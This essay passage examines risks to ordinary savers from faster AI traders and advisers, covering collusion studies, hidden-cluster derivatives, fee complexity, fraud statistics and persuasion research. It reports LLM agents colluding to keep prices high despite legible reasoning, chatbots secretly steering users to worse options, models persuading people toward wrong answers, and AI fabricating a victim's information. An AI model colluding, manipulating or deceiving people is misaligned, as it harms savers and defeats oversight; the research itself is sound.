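Q-learning programs learn only from their own results. Language models can also read, plan and talk to each other, and researchers have begun to test them as traders. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five models acted as buyers and five as sellers over 30 rounds of trading. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages, and less when a simulated regulator monitored them. Mixing models from different companies did not always reduce collusion, although sellers running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more than those running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (both models are now well out of date).

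Reading the models' written reasoning doesn't reliably expose collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

High prices alone don't prove collusion either, since some may result from poor trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which human traders reliably settle on the competitive price, and none of the three groups of models fully settled on it. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, and few researchers have observed such agents trading together in a live market.

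### What a false price costs someone who rarely trades

Suppose a woman in Mumbai owned shares in the 12 banks on 17 January 2024. If she didn't trade that day, she still had the same shares in the evening. If she sold some at 9.22, she got a better price than she would have at the close. A saver who trades at a random moment is about as likely to gain as to lose from a false price that doesn't last. If SEBI is right, Jane Street's profits came from people who bought calls or sold puts while the index was artificially high.

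Savers who trade at predictable times are less safe. If a pension fund always buys at the closing price on the last day of the month, a manipulator can push that price up first. Declining to trade doesn't protect people who have a contract that depends on a market price. In the 2000s, traders at several large banks got false figures into Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that set the payments on many home loans.

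Collusion, by contrast, can raise costs for as long as it lasts. Suppose it adds 0.5 per cent to the cost of selling one share and buying another. A saver who replaces a tenth of her shares each year would lose an extra 0.05 per cent a year. At the turnover of Taiwan's market in the 1990s, she would lose nearly 1.5 per cent a year. Less accurate prices could also direct money to the wrong companies, which would harm even people who never trade.

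Competition between fast traders limits both problems. Anyone who notices that a share worth $100 is selling for $101 can profit by selling it, and the manipulator then has to keep buying overpriced shares to hold the price up. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives this argument some support. In its simulated market, the price stayed closer to the asset's value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But random traders are easy to improve on, and the simulation had no manipulator.

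The Indian case shows why competition may not be enough. By SEBI's account, other traders pushed the banks' shares down all morning while Jane Street pushed them up. This resistance helped make the scheme expensive, but Jane Street's ₹616 million loss was small compared with its ₹7.35 billion profit on options. Competitors also have to recognise a false price, which is hard because a burst of buying could come from a manipulator or from somebody with good news. Jane Street says it was itself correcting a false price.

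A newcomer could break up tacit collusion by trading more boldly than the others. But if the newcomer is a copy of the existing traders, it may learn to trade just as cautiously. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that traders trained on similar data may share their errors, and that a market that handles independent errors well may not handle shared ones.

Where competitors do correct false prices, faster minds would probably correct them sooner. If ems running at 1,000 times human speed needed a subjective week to correct a price, the price would stay wrong for about ten minutes of calendar time. A saver who trades once a year would be unlikely to sell in those ten minutes.

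## Can an investment be made too complex for its buyer to judge?

A false price in a busy market seldom lasts long, but a saver who buys a bad contract may be stuck with it for years. In the first section's example, a woman accepts bonds in exchange for her shares without seeing that the contract's fortieth clause makes them nearly worthless. A good adviser would have spotted the clause. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes investments with a flaw that even the fastest adviser could not find, if computer scientists are right about which problems are hard.

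### A trap in plain sight

Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977. Finding the two factors from 39,888,977 takes much longer, and with a thousand-digit number no existing computer could do it in a reasonable time. Suppose a contract contains such a number, and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the factors. Only whoever wrote the contract knows the factors and can estimate what it is worth.

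Nobody sells contracts like that, but Arora and colleagues showed that a seller could get a similar effect with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks build from many loans. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages of $1 million each and sells two claims on the repayments. The senior claim gets the first $80 million and the junior claim gets the rest. If borrowers default independently, and 15 per cent default instead of 10, the pool loses $5 million more on average, but the senior claim loses only about $150,000 more. Its buyer doesn't need to know much about the mortgages, so the design should protect against adverse selection. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that it does, for a bank that sells a single pool and keeps the junior claim.

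A bank that sells many products can choose which loans go into each one. Suppose it has 12 loans of six types, A to F, with two of each. Borrowers will never repay loans of types A and B, but only the bank knows this. Every other loan repays $150. The bank builds four products of three loans each. Each product pays its buyer $300 unless more than one of its loans defaults, and the bank keeps whatever is left over.

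| Product | Bad loans spread out | Bad loans concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, E, F | A, B, D |
| 3 | B, C, E | C, E, F |
| 4 | B, D, F | D, E, F |
| Buyers receive | $1,200 | $600 |
| Bank keeps | $0 | $600 |

The bank has the same loans in both cases. By putting both bad types into products 1 and 2, it makes those products fail and keeps half the money.

A buyer who doesn't know which types of loan are bad can still notice that some products have unusually many types in common. A graph can show this, with a dot for each type of loan and each product, and a line from each product to every type it contains. Any two products share exactly one type when the bank spreads the bad loans out, but when it concentrates them, products 1 and 2 are both joined to A and B. A group of dots with unusually many lines between them is called a dense subgraph, or dense cluster.

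In a large portfolio the cluster can be much harder to see. In Arora and colleagues' model, even good loans default half the time, so a product of 100 good loans has about 50 defaults, give or take 5. If the product pays out unless more than 65 loans default, it fails about once in 1,000 times. If the bank slips in 30 bad loans, it fails 45 per cent of the time, even though the other 70 are chosen at random.

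Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post about the result, describes a hypothetical bank with 1,000 types of loan and 1,000 products. If 50 of the types are bad, a buyer checking every possible group of 50 would have to check about 10^85 groups, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods can find some clusters, but Arora and colleagues argue that a careful seller can choose a cluster's size and density so that no known method finds it.

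### How much does the buyer lose?

Arora and colleagues compare what a portfolio pays when no loan types are bad with the least it could pay when twice as many are bad as buyers expect. The table gives the difference as a multiple of the loss from owning the loans directly. N is the number of loan types, M is the number of products, and D is the number of loans in each product. The numbers in brackets use N = 10,000, M = 2,500 and D = 400. They are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

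| Product | Buyer can check for a cluster | Buyer cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Pays all or nothing | N/(M√D) (0.2) | √(N/M) (2) |
| Senior claim that loses value gradually | N/(MD) (0.01) | √(N/(MD)) (0.1) |

The all-or-nothing product is worse than owning the loans directly if buyers can't check it. For the senior claim, a hidden cluster makes the buyer's loss ten times as large, but that is still only a tenth of the loss without the product. Arora and colleagues argue that senior claims behave more like all-or-nothing products in practice, because even a small loss can lower the credit rating and make the price collapse. The harm is greatest for products built from other all-or-nothing products. A buyer who can check them loses almost nothing, but one who can't may lose nearly the whole payout.

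Buyers who suspect a trap will pay less, so honest sellers lose money. In one of Arora and colleagues' numerical examples, distrust costs a seller 6.23 per cent of the portfolio's full value if it sells the loans directly. If it instead sells many all-or-nothing products backed by the loans, it loses 2.34 per cent when buyers can check the products and 8.54 per cent when they can't. A seller that sold nothing would lose 9 per cent, so selling products that buyers can't check would be barely better than not selling at all.

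Suing may not help either, because in some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank rigged the products even after they see which loans defaulted.

### Does the hardness assumption still hold?

The argument assumes that no efficient method can tell a random graph from one in which somebody has planted a suitable dense cluster. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. The Princeton post calls the problem NP-complete. Unless every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve (P = NP), that would mean some graphs are hard, but not necessarily typical ones. In a comment below the post, Barak explained that the paper needs the stronger assumption that typical graphs are hard.

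As of December 2026, nobody has proved or publicly refuted this assumption. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, studied a closely related problem, in which the hidden group has a line between every pair of dots. In a random graph with a million dots, a group of more than about 40 can be detected in principle, but the known efficient methods need groups of roughly several hundred. Kunisky and Mao improved these methods but did not get past the basic barrier, which has held for decades. For clusters that are merely denser than their surroundings, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives further evidence that the problem is hard, though that evidence rests on a heuristic.

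AI has recently settled many old questions in this field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists dozens of computer science results that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of the titles concerns hidden clusters. Later that month, OpenAI published a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long a central logic puzzle takes to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation doesn't show that P = NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. The refutation doesn't break Arora and colleagues' assumption either, but it shows that a conjecture's long survival is weak evidence that it will withstand AI. A practical proof that P = NP would break the assumption, because a cluster is easy to check once found.

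Keith Irwin, another commenter on the Princeton post, objected that Arora and colleagues never worked out how long it would take to check products of the size banks actually sell. A greedy seller would be easy to catch. Suppose a bank with 1,000 types of loan puts 40 bad loans, drawn from 50 bad types, into each of 100 products. Any two of these products would have about 36 types in common, compared with about 10 for an ordinary pair, and a laptop could find the overlap in seconds. The need to avoid detection therefore limits how much a seller can take. Barak conceded that the paper didn't study real products, but pointed out that in practice buyers ran simple simulations, which would miss planted clusters.

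Sellers may not need hard mathematics. In a shorter article with the same title (2011), Arora and colleagues recall that the US securities regulator accused Goldman Sachs of letting an investor who was betting against a product called Abacus help choose the mortgages behind it. The buyers, who didn't know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, lost almost $1 billion within months. Disclosing this would have been enough to warn them.

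### What a faster adviser could do

If the assumption holds, thinking faster barely helps the buyer. Suppose the time needed to check a product doubles with each extra type of loan. An adviser who thinks 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more types in the same time, and the seller could add ten more almost effortlessly. The seller's advantage comes from having built the product, so a slow human seller could use the same trick against a digital mind.

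However, a digital mind might discover, through better reasoning, an efficient method that nobody has published. Savers would then be safe only if their advisers knew it too.

### Prices that people cannot follow

Most complicated investments are far easier to analyse than a hidden cluster, but buyers still struggle to judge them because they have limited time and skill. Bruce Carlin's *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (2009) models firms that make their prices complicated to stop some customers from learning which firm is cheapest.

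A simplified version shows why this pays. Suppose five firms sell the same fund to 100 savers. The fund costs $10 a year per saver to run, and savers will pay up to $50. Sixty of them understand the fees and choose the cheapest firm, while the other 40 choose at random. A firm can always charge $50 and sell only to the eight savers who pick it at random, for a profit of $320, so it won't cut its price to win the others if that would earn it less. Competition therefore brings each firm's profit down to $320 but no lower, and savers pay $26 on average.

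If the firms now split their fees into so many parts that only 20 savers understand them, each firm has 16 confused customers and earns $640. The average saver pays $42. Even the 20 who understand the fees pay more, because the lowest price any firm would charge rises from about $15 to about $28.

More competition doesn't solve the problem. In this example, ten firms would charge the same average price as five and collect the same total profit. Carlin found that prices may even rise as firms enter the market, because each firm can respond to new rivals by adding complexity.

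### Structured products in Europe

European banks sell households many structured products, whose returns depend on a formula. For example, a bank might offer a one-year note for $1,000 that pays 12 per cent unless share prices fall sharply. If the saver has an 80 per cent chance of getting $1,120 and a 20 per cent chance of getting about $600, the note returns about $1,016 on average. A deposit paying 3 per cent would return $1,030 without that risk.

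*Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017) used a computer to analyse the text of the formulas for 55,000 such products, which banks issued between 2002 and 2010. It measured complexity mainly by counting the separate features in each formula. It also recorded the headline rate, which is the best-case return (12 per cent in the example).

The products grew more complex over the period. As ordinary interest rates fell, the products' headline rates fell less, and risky products became more common. In a 2015 version of the study, Célérier and Vallée report that products with complex formulas had higher headline rates, more often exposed savers to a complete loss, earned banks more, and later performed worse. *What Drives Financial Complexity?*, another early version, finds that complex products had higher markups, and that banks and other distributors sold products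 of greater complexity if their customers knew less about investing.

Carlin's model predicts this pattern, but the data don't prove that complexity caused the markups. Demand from savers who wanted high headline rates may have led to both. Markups on such products can be large. The finance researchers Brian Henderson and Neil Pearson estimated in 2011 that buyers of 64 American structured products paid an average of 8 per cent more than the products were worth.

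A fast adviser could do far more here than against a hidden cluster. An honest program that read every formula and fee schedule could tell all 100 savers in the example which fund was cheapest, and competition would push the price towards $10. But sellers would respond. *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication* (Carlin and Manso, 2010) shows in a model of mutual funds that teaching investors more can lead firms to add complexity and leave investors worse off. If the sellers were digital minds, they could write new terms as fast as the adviser could read them.

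### Refusing to buy

A saver can refuse to buy anything she can't value. She gives up little by doing so as long as shares, plain bonds and deposits remain available. If the best returns in a fast-growing economy came only through complicated contracts, refusing them would protect her absolute wealth, but her share of all wealth would fall.

Refusing complex products also doesn't keep them out of her savings entirely. A bank share is a simple contract, but the bank may own thousands of complex ones. Professionals struggle to value these too. According to Arora and colleagues, sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product can differ by 17 per cent.

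### Standard contracts

If many people buy the same contract, one careful reader can warn them all, and sellers can't add a new clause for each customer. A standard fee stated as a single number would remove the confusion in Carlin's model. Regulators can go further and ban some products, which a later section covers.

Standard wording doesn't stop a seller from choosing bad loans or packing them unfairly. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, therefore proposes standardising the graph itself. The seller must use a fixed pattern and decides only which type of loan goes in each place. If the bank in the small example had to use the pattern from the first column of the table, no two types would appear together in more than one product. Whichever two types were bad, at most one product would fail and buyers would get at least $900.

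For large portfolios, Zuckerman uses graphs called expanders, which provably contain no harmful clusters, and shows that a dishonest seller can do little better with them than an honest seller who places loans at random. Any buyer can check that the seller used the right pattern. But the proof assumes that the risk of a group of loans depends only on how many of them are bad, and somebody still has to persuade or force sellers to adopt the pattern. Buyers still bear the losses that the bad loans would cause if spread fairly.

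### Sellers who keep some of the risk

A seller who shares the losses has a reason to sell good loans, but the strength of that incentive depends on which part of the risk the seller keeps. Suppose a bank sells ten products, each made of 100 loans of $1, and keeps the junior claims, which bear the first $20 of losses on each product. The bank knows that 200 of the loans are worthless. If it puts 20 of them in each product, it bears the whole $200 loss. If it fills two products with the bad loans, it loses $40 and the buyers lose $160, so keeping the junior claims gives it a reason to concentrate the bad loans.

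The bank would have no such reason if it kept a fifth of every claim in every product, because it would then lose $40 wherever it put the bad loans. But the buyers would bear the other four fifths of the losses, so the bank could still profit by selling bad loans at the price of good ones.

### Contracts that a computer can check

A seller could also attach a mathematical proof that a contract has some property, such as never charging more than a stated fee. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a simple program can check one if the seller writes it in a suitable language, such as Lean. A slow saver could therefore rely on a proof from a much faster mind without trusting or understanding that mind.

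Some properties have no known short proof. For example, an honest bank that packed its loans at random would have no simple way to prove that its graph contained no dense cluster. Zuckerman's fixed patterns avoid this problem because they come with a proof.

It is also easy to prove the wrong thing. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that somebody may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a different statement than the one intended. A dishonest seller could do this on purpose. Suppose a proof correctly shows that no single charge exceeds 1 per cent of the account. If the contract allows a charge every trading day, the saver could still lose 92 per cent of her money in a year. She or someone she trusts has to understand exactly what was proved, though she doesn't have to read the proof itself.

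A proof about a contract also can't establish facts about the world. It can show that a bond will pay the saver $100 if the borrower repays the loan, but it can't show that the borrower will repay.

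## Can people be deceived or talked out of their savings?

A saver who rarely trades and refuses every contract she can't value avoids most of the losses described so far. But she still controls the account, so anyone who can influence her can reach her money without knowing anything about markets.

In a fraud, somebody tells an investor something false, such as that her bank is about to fail. An adviser can also persuade her without saying anything false. He might truthfully describe five people who grew rich by backing a new company, and not mention the hundreds who lost money. She could also lose access to reliable records, and no longer know what she owns or whether she is receiving what it earns. Checking facts can expose a fraud, but it would find nothing false in the adviser's five stories, and it doesn't work if the only records to check against are false.

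Digital minds that obeyed the law only as well as people do now would commit a lot of fraud. If they were more honest than people, persuasion would become the larger danger.

### What Americans report losing to investment fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, puts losses to investment fraud in 2025 at $8.65 billion, more than for any other crime it lists. The losses rise steeply with age.

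| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 6,102 | $163 million | $27,000 |
| 30–39 | 10,996 | $565 million | $51,000 |
| 40–49 | 13,737 | $1.15 billion | $84,000 |
| 50–59 | 12,773 | $1.75 billion | $137,000 |
| 60 and over | 16,926 | $3.52 billion | $208,000 |

Almost all the remaining losses came from people who gave no age. Losses to investment fraud among people aged 60 and over nearly doubled in a year, from $1.83 billion.

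Most of the money went to fake cryptocurrency investments. According to the FBI, these frauds usually work as follows:

1. The scammer makes contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and moves the conversation to a private messaging service.
2. The scammer or a group of supposed experts recommends an investment platform, which is fake.
3. The platform shows the victim large profits, and offers loans so that she can invest more.
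4. When she tries to withdraw her money, the platform demands taxes and fees first. Then the scammers disappear.
5. Someone else may offer to recover the money, for another fee.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has similar figures. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) reports that Americans said they lost $15.9 billion to all kinds of fraud in 2025, about half of it to investment scams. The two agencies' totals can't be added together, because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC.

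The FTC's figure for older people is much lower than the FBI's. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, including $1.06 billion to investment scams (Rijo, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, 2026). One likely reason is that the FTC left the FBI's complaints out of its analysis by age. Also, fewer than half of the fraud reports it received gave an age.

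### How much of this involves AI?

In 2025, 4,356 people told the FBI about investment frauds that involved AI. They lost $632 million, or 7 per cent of all reported losses to investment fraud. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to recommend an investment.

The true share is probably higher, because many victims wouldn't know that a program had written the messages. But the figure doesn't show how much money AI caused people to lose, since some victims would have lost just as much to a human scammer.

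AI could matter more by making each attempt cheaper. Suppose a human scammer spends $500 worth of time on each target and succeeds with one in 200. Each success costs $100,000, so only rich victims are profitable. If a program can do the same work for $5 a target, each success costs only $5,000 even if just one attempt in 1,000 works. It would then be profitable to pursue people with modest savings for just as long and with the same personal attention.

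### Most victims never complain

An analysis of earlier FTC surveys found that only 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that rate held for every kind of loss, true losses would be about 20 times the reported ones. But people who lose $200,000 are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $50, and nobody knows how much more likely.

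The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025. The GAO, which audits the US government, recommended a single government-wide estimate of losses to scams, but the FBI disagreed.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that the true cost of online crime in 2025 was $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the group multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number. If so, its AI figure adds no new evidence about AI.

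### Older people as a test case

Research on older people is the closest available evidence about owners with weaker judgement than the people around them. The comparison is limited because most older people have good judgement, and even a confused person is much closer in ability to a human swindler than any human would be to a mind that thought 1,000 times as fast.

Americans aged about 62 to 80 hold around 51 per cent of the country's wealth, according to Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026). In the FBI's data, people aged 60 and over suffered 49 per cent of the investment fraud losses for which the victim's age is known. On these figures, older people lost no more in proportion to their wealth than younger people did, so their larger losses don't show that they are easier to fool.

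According to the FTC (2025), older people reported losing money to fraud less often than younger adults in 2024, and in about three quarters of their fraud reports they had lost no money. But they were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report losing more than $100,000. In 2025, the 6 per cent of older victims who lost that much accounted for 70 per cent of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

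Michael Finke and colleagues found that Americans' scores on a test of financial knowledge fell steadily after age 60, but their confidence in their financial decisions did not. Someone who doesn't notice the decline has little reason to ask for help.

A 2023 study by Lei Yu and colleagues tested how 644 older people, most of them in their eighties, responded when contacted on behalf of an invented government agency. About one in six went along without apparent suspicion, and this group knew the least about scams.

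People who ask for help with their money can be exploited by the helper. When Janey Peterson and colleagues interviewed more than 4,000 older people in New York State, nearly 5 per cent said they had been financially exploited, more than half of them by a relative. People who rely on digital minds to manage their affairs would face a similar danger from unfaithful advisers, which a later section covers.

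Even so, older Americans as a group keep almost all of their wealth. American households own roughly $170 trillion, so people aged 62 to 80 hold about $85 trillion. The FTC's estimates of older people's losses range from about 0.02 to 0.14 per cent of that a year, though a few people lose everything. Even the highest estimate is far below the 3.8 percentage points a year that individual investors in Taiwan lost by trading.

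An owner who makes two financial decisions a year can make at most two mistakes a year, however fast the persuader thinks, but one of them could involve the whole account.

### Can AI out-persuade a person?

In one set of experiments, people took a quiz for money while a partner in a text chat argued for a right or wrong answer that the researchers had chosen. The partner was either a language model or a human who earned money for persuading them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the models were generally more persuasive than the humans.

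In the first experiment, people who took the quiz alone answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly. The score fell to about 62 per cent when a human argued for wrong answers, and to about 55 per cent when the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When the model argued for right answers, the score rose to about 82 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for human partners. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek V3, was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. Both models are now well out of date.

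As the quiz went on, people saw that the models' advice was unreliable and followed it less. Savers may not learn for years that investment advice was bad, whereas a quiz reveals this within minutes. A fake platform that shows invented profits even gives its victims false evidence that the advice is good.

Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested consumer choices more directly by asking 233 people to discuss decisions, such as which product to buy, with a chatbot. Some chatbots had hidden instructions to steer people towards a worse option. In the financial scenarios, about 62 per cent of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot moved towards the worse option, compared with 36 per cent of those who talked to a neutral one. Giving the chatbot a list of established psychological tricks made it no more effective. But the purchases were imaginary, so participants lost no money by choosing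 badly.

In the largest study of AI persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could change the political views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive, but both methods also tended to make their claims less accurate. If the same is true of financial advice, some of the most persuasive messages will contain errors that a checker could find.

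### From a quiz to a life's savings

None of these experiments involved much money. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with human persuaders, and its participants earned about $11 for roughly 40 minutes. A wrong answer in such a study costs participants very little, so they have little reason to check the advice they get.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a real investment. Participants believe they are testing an AI-driven investment platform. They divide an imaginary sum between fictional funds and can later change the division. The researchers then offer them a consultation with a professional adviser about using the same strategy for their own savings, and let them invest a bonus payment in it. Their responses help show whether they have really changed their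 minds or are only being polite. However, the bonus is far smaller than a pension, and participants can't go home and discuss the decision with a spouse.

People probably take more care over a pension decision than over a quiz question. They have more time, and they can ask friends, compare offers or do nothing. A result of 15 percentage points in a quiz therefore doesn't mean that a model could talk 15 per cent of savers out of their money.

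But the experiments gave the persuader little time. A real persuader could work on somebody for months, learn what frightens them and start with small requests. Complaints to the FBI show that humans already talk people out of very large sums this way. The experiments show that models can match or beat paid human persuaders in short conversations. Together, these findings make it likely that AI could talk some people out of large sums, but they don't show how many.

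### When every screen is false

The essay about French nobles, described in the first section, argues that savings are safe only while their owners can get true information about them. The law can't help an owner who doesn't know she has been wronged, or can't prove it. If AI made false records easy enough to produce and convincing enough, individuals could lose their holdings while governments, companies and courts continued to work.

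In the essay's main example, malicious software infects the home network of a man who spends most of his life online. From then on, AI models invent everything he sees. His brokerage account shows his shares in the chip maker Nvidia as worthless. The news reports a disaster at the company, and in video after video, commentators he trusts explain what went wrong. The next day, some colleagues agree that the price has crashed, while others say it has soared. He phones the police, but suspects the person who answers is not a police officer.

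The essay calls this a crude case and predicts that real losses will come through legal manoeuvres that owners can't assess. For example, a company's main shareholders might have another firm they own buy out the other shareholders cheaply.

Smaller versions of the false screen already exist. The fake platforms described in complaints to the FBI show profits that nobody has made. In another common fraud, the victim gets a false security alert, often in a bank's name, and moves her money to "protect" it. The FTC notes that often the only limit on victims' losses is the money they have.

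However, showing the man in the example a screen with false information doesn't move his Nvidia shares. He still owns them until he sells them or gives somebody the means to do so. Whoever deceives him has to get him to give an instruction based on the false belief, or keep him from acting when he should. The second may be easier, because he will start asking questions if he sees a crash but has no reason to if he sees a healthy balance.

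### Separate record-keepers

When Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. He could deceive them for years because his firm both managed their money and claimed to hold it.

An independent custodian makes it much harder for an investment manager to deceive people about what they own. A custodian is a company that holds securities for their owner and keeps a record of them, while the manager decides what to buy. The owner can then compare the manager's statement with the custodian's.

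The United States has a further record. A central depository is the registered holder of most shares, brokers and banks have accounts with it, and savers have accounts with those brokers and banks. If a broker's customer statements add up to a million shares in a company but its account at the depository holds only 600,000, something is wrong. The US securities regulator's inspector general concluded that a check with the depository could have exposed Madoff. Nobody had compared its records with his false ones. A digital mind could make such comparisons every minute for every account.

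Separate records protect owners only if the firms that keep and check them are independent. If copies of one digital mind ran the manager, the custodian and the auditor, a single error or corrupt instruction could affect all three.

### Several ways of finding out

The same is true of the ways the owner gets information. Suppose she checks her balance on her phone, by letter and at a branch, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false. If the three are independent, the chance that all are false is one in a million. If she instead uses three apps on the same phone, one infection could falsify them all, so the chance is still 1 per cent.

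Officials give similar advice about urgent requests for money that appear to come from relatives. They tell people to call the relative on a number they already know, not the one in the message, according to Delozier, who writes for the trade site HousingWire. Calling back works even against a perfect copy of the relative's voice, unless the scammer also controls the phone line.

In the essay's example, too, the man learns that something is wrong from colleagues whose screens show different news. To deceive him fully, an attacker would have to deceive everyone he meets or keep him from meeting them. The essay accepts that institutions could provide reliable information even if nobody could trust the internet, for example by carving headlines in stone and delivering them to subscribers, but it adds that an enemy could deliver forgeries.

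### Time to check

Delays help because they give people time to learn the truth. When victims report a bank transfer quickly, the FBI asks the banks to freeze it. In 2024 this process froze $469 million of the $651.5 million that victims had sent. Among the cases involving older people in 2025, it froze about half, or $32.9 million of $65.4 million.

If every large withdrawal took three days, more victims could change their minds in time. The delay could be much shorter if the owner had an honest checker that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human, because one hour would give it about six weeks of subjective time. In an economy that doubled every month, money that sat idle for three days would miss growth of about 7 per cent. The owner could avoid most of this loss by keeping her money invested until the transfer went through.

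### An AI that checks for the owner

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that seven leading AI models were better than a comparison group of 1,201 people at spotting fraudulent investments and at resisting pressure to agree with an investor. It tested whether models trained to please their users would agree with somebody already excited about a fraudulent investment, as people worry they will. The models had 3,360 conversations with investors, some of whom had already made up their minds and pushed for agreement. The conversations covered 12 investment scenarios, some legitimate, some merely risky and some fraudulent.

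This is encouraging for savers who can ask a model before they pay. But the frauds in the experiment promised returns that ranged from statistically implausible to mathematically impossible, so the offer itself contained the evidence of fraud. A model has much less evidence to go on if the offer looks ordinary and the documents behind it are forged.

Fraudsters would also adapt. A checker that misses one false story in 1,000 gives good protection against somebody who writes a single story, but a digital mind could write thousands, test them on its own copy of the checker and send only the ones that pass. The checker would do better if it could consult records that the fraudster can't change, such as the depository's. Its messages would also have to reach the owner by a safe route, since software that can fake news can also fake reassuring messages from the checker.

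Some victims ignore warnings, but many listen. The FBI runs an operation called Level Up, in which it contacts people who seem to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. It estimates that the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

### When nothing is false

These defences work less well against an adviser who tells no lies. The custodian's records would confirm that the investment exists, and a fact-checker would confirm every story the adviser told about people who grew rich. A good checker could still tell the owner what the adviser left out, but she would then have to decide which of two persuasive minds to believe without fully understanding either.

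Teaching people how AI works may help a little. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people play the part of a language model in training, then face scenarios in which someone tries to get them to donate or pay. One participant who had done the exercise still agreed to pay because "the model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out", accepting the persuader's word on the point that most needed checking.

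An owner can also limit withdrawals before anyone tries to persuade her. If her custodian will release no more than 5 per cent of her savings in any year, she would still have about 60 per cent of them, before any growth, after being cheated of the full amount ten years in a row. The limit protects her even when she can't tell who is honest. But she might one day need more money for a good reason, so there has to be some way to lift the limit, and a persuader would then try to talk her into lifting it. Requiring a long wait or another person's consent would make this harder, and a later section describes legal arrangements that do so.

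## Does holding an index fund and hardly trading keep savings safe?

A saver loses to better traders only when she trades. Her yearly loss is her turnover multiplied by her loss per dollar traded.

| Investor | Traded each year, as a share of savings | Loss on each dollar traded | Savings lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiree | 4% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Retiree who gets terrible prices | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
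| Active trader | 200% | 1% | 2% |

The retiree in the second row gets far worse prices than the trader but loses less than half as much. If she needs the full 4 per cent to live on, she has to sell 5 per cent, and her loss rises to 1 per cent.

She can also get better prices by selling a little of everything she owns, because someone who does that probably has no secret information about any one company. Finance researchers Marco Sammon and John Shim studied trades in which index funds scale all their holdings up or down as customers add or withdraw money. They found no sign that funds lose on these trades, according to a summary by Alpha Architect, an investment research site.

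### Sharpe's arithmetic

The best-known argument for index funds comes from the economist William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). Sharpe calls investors passive if they always hold every security in a market in proportion to its value, and active otherwise. He shows that the average active dollar must earn the same as the average passive dollar before costs, and less after costs.

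Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and gain 10 per cent in a year. Passive investors own 40 per cent of every company, so they gain $4 billion on their $40 billion. The remaining $6 billion goes to active investors, who started with $60 billion, so they also earn 10 per cent on average. If one active fund earns 15 per cent by choosing the best shares, the other active investors must earn less than 10 per cent on average. Active investors also pay for research and much more trading.

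The result doesn't depend on how clever the active investors are. If digital minds did all the active trading, they could win only at one another's expense, and the index holder would still get her 10 per cent. She would also benefit from their work, because when she sold a share they had studied for subjective years, she would get roughly what it was worth without knowing anything about the company.

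### Who pays for accurate prices?

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't be perfectly accurate if information is costly. If they were, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop being accurate. Prices therefore have to stay just inaccurate enough for investors who do research to recover its cost.

Suppose it costs $1 million a year to research a company, and the first trader to do it can make $3 million because its shares are mispriced. Others will join in, and the price will become more accurate until one more trader doing the research would barely earn back the $1 million. If cheap digital minds cut the cost to $1,000, competition would remove much smaller errors, and the people on the other side of these trades would lose less.

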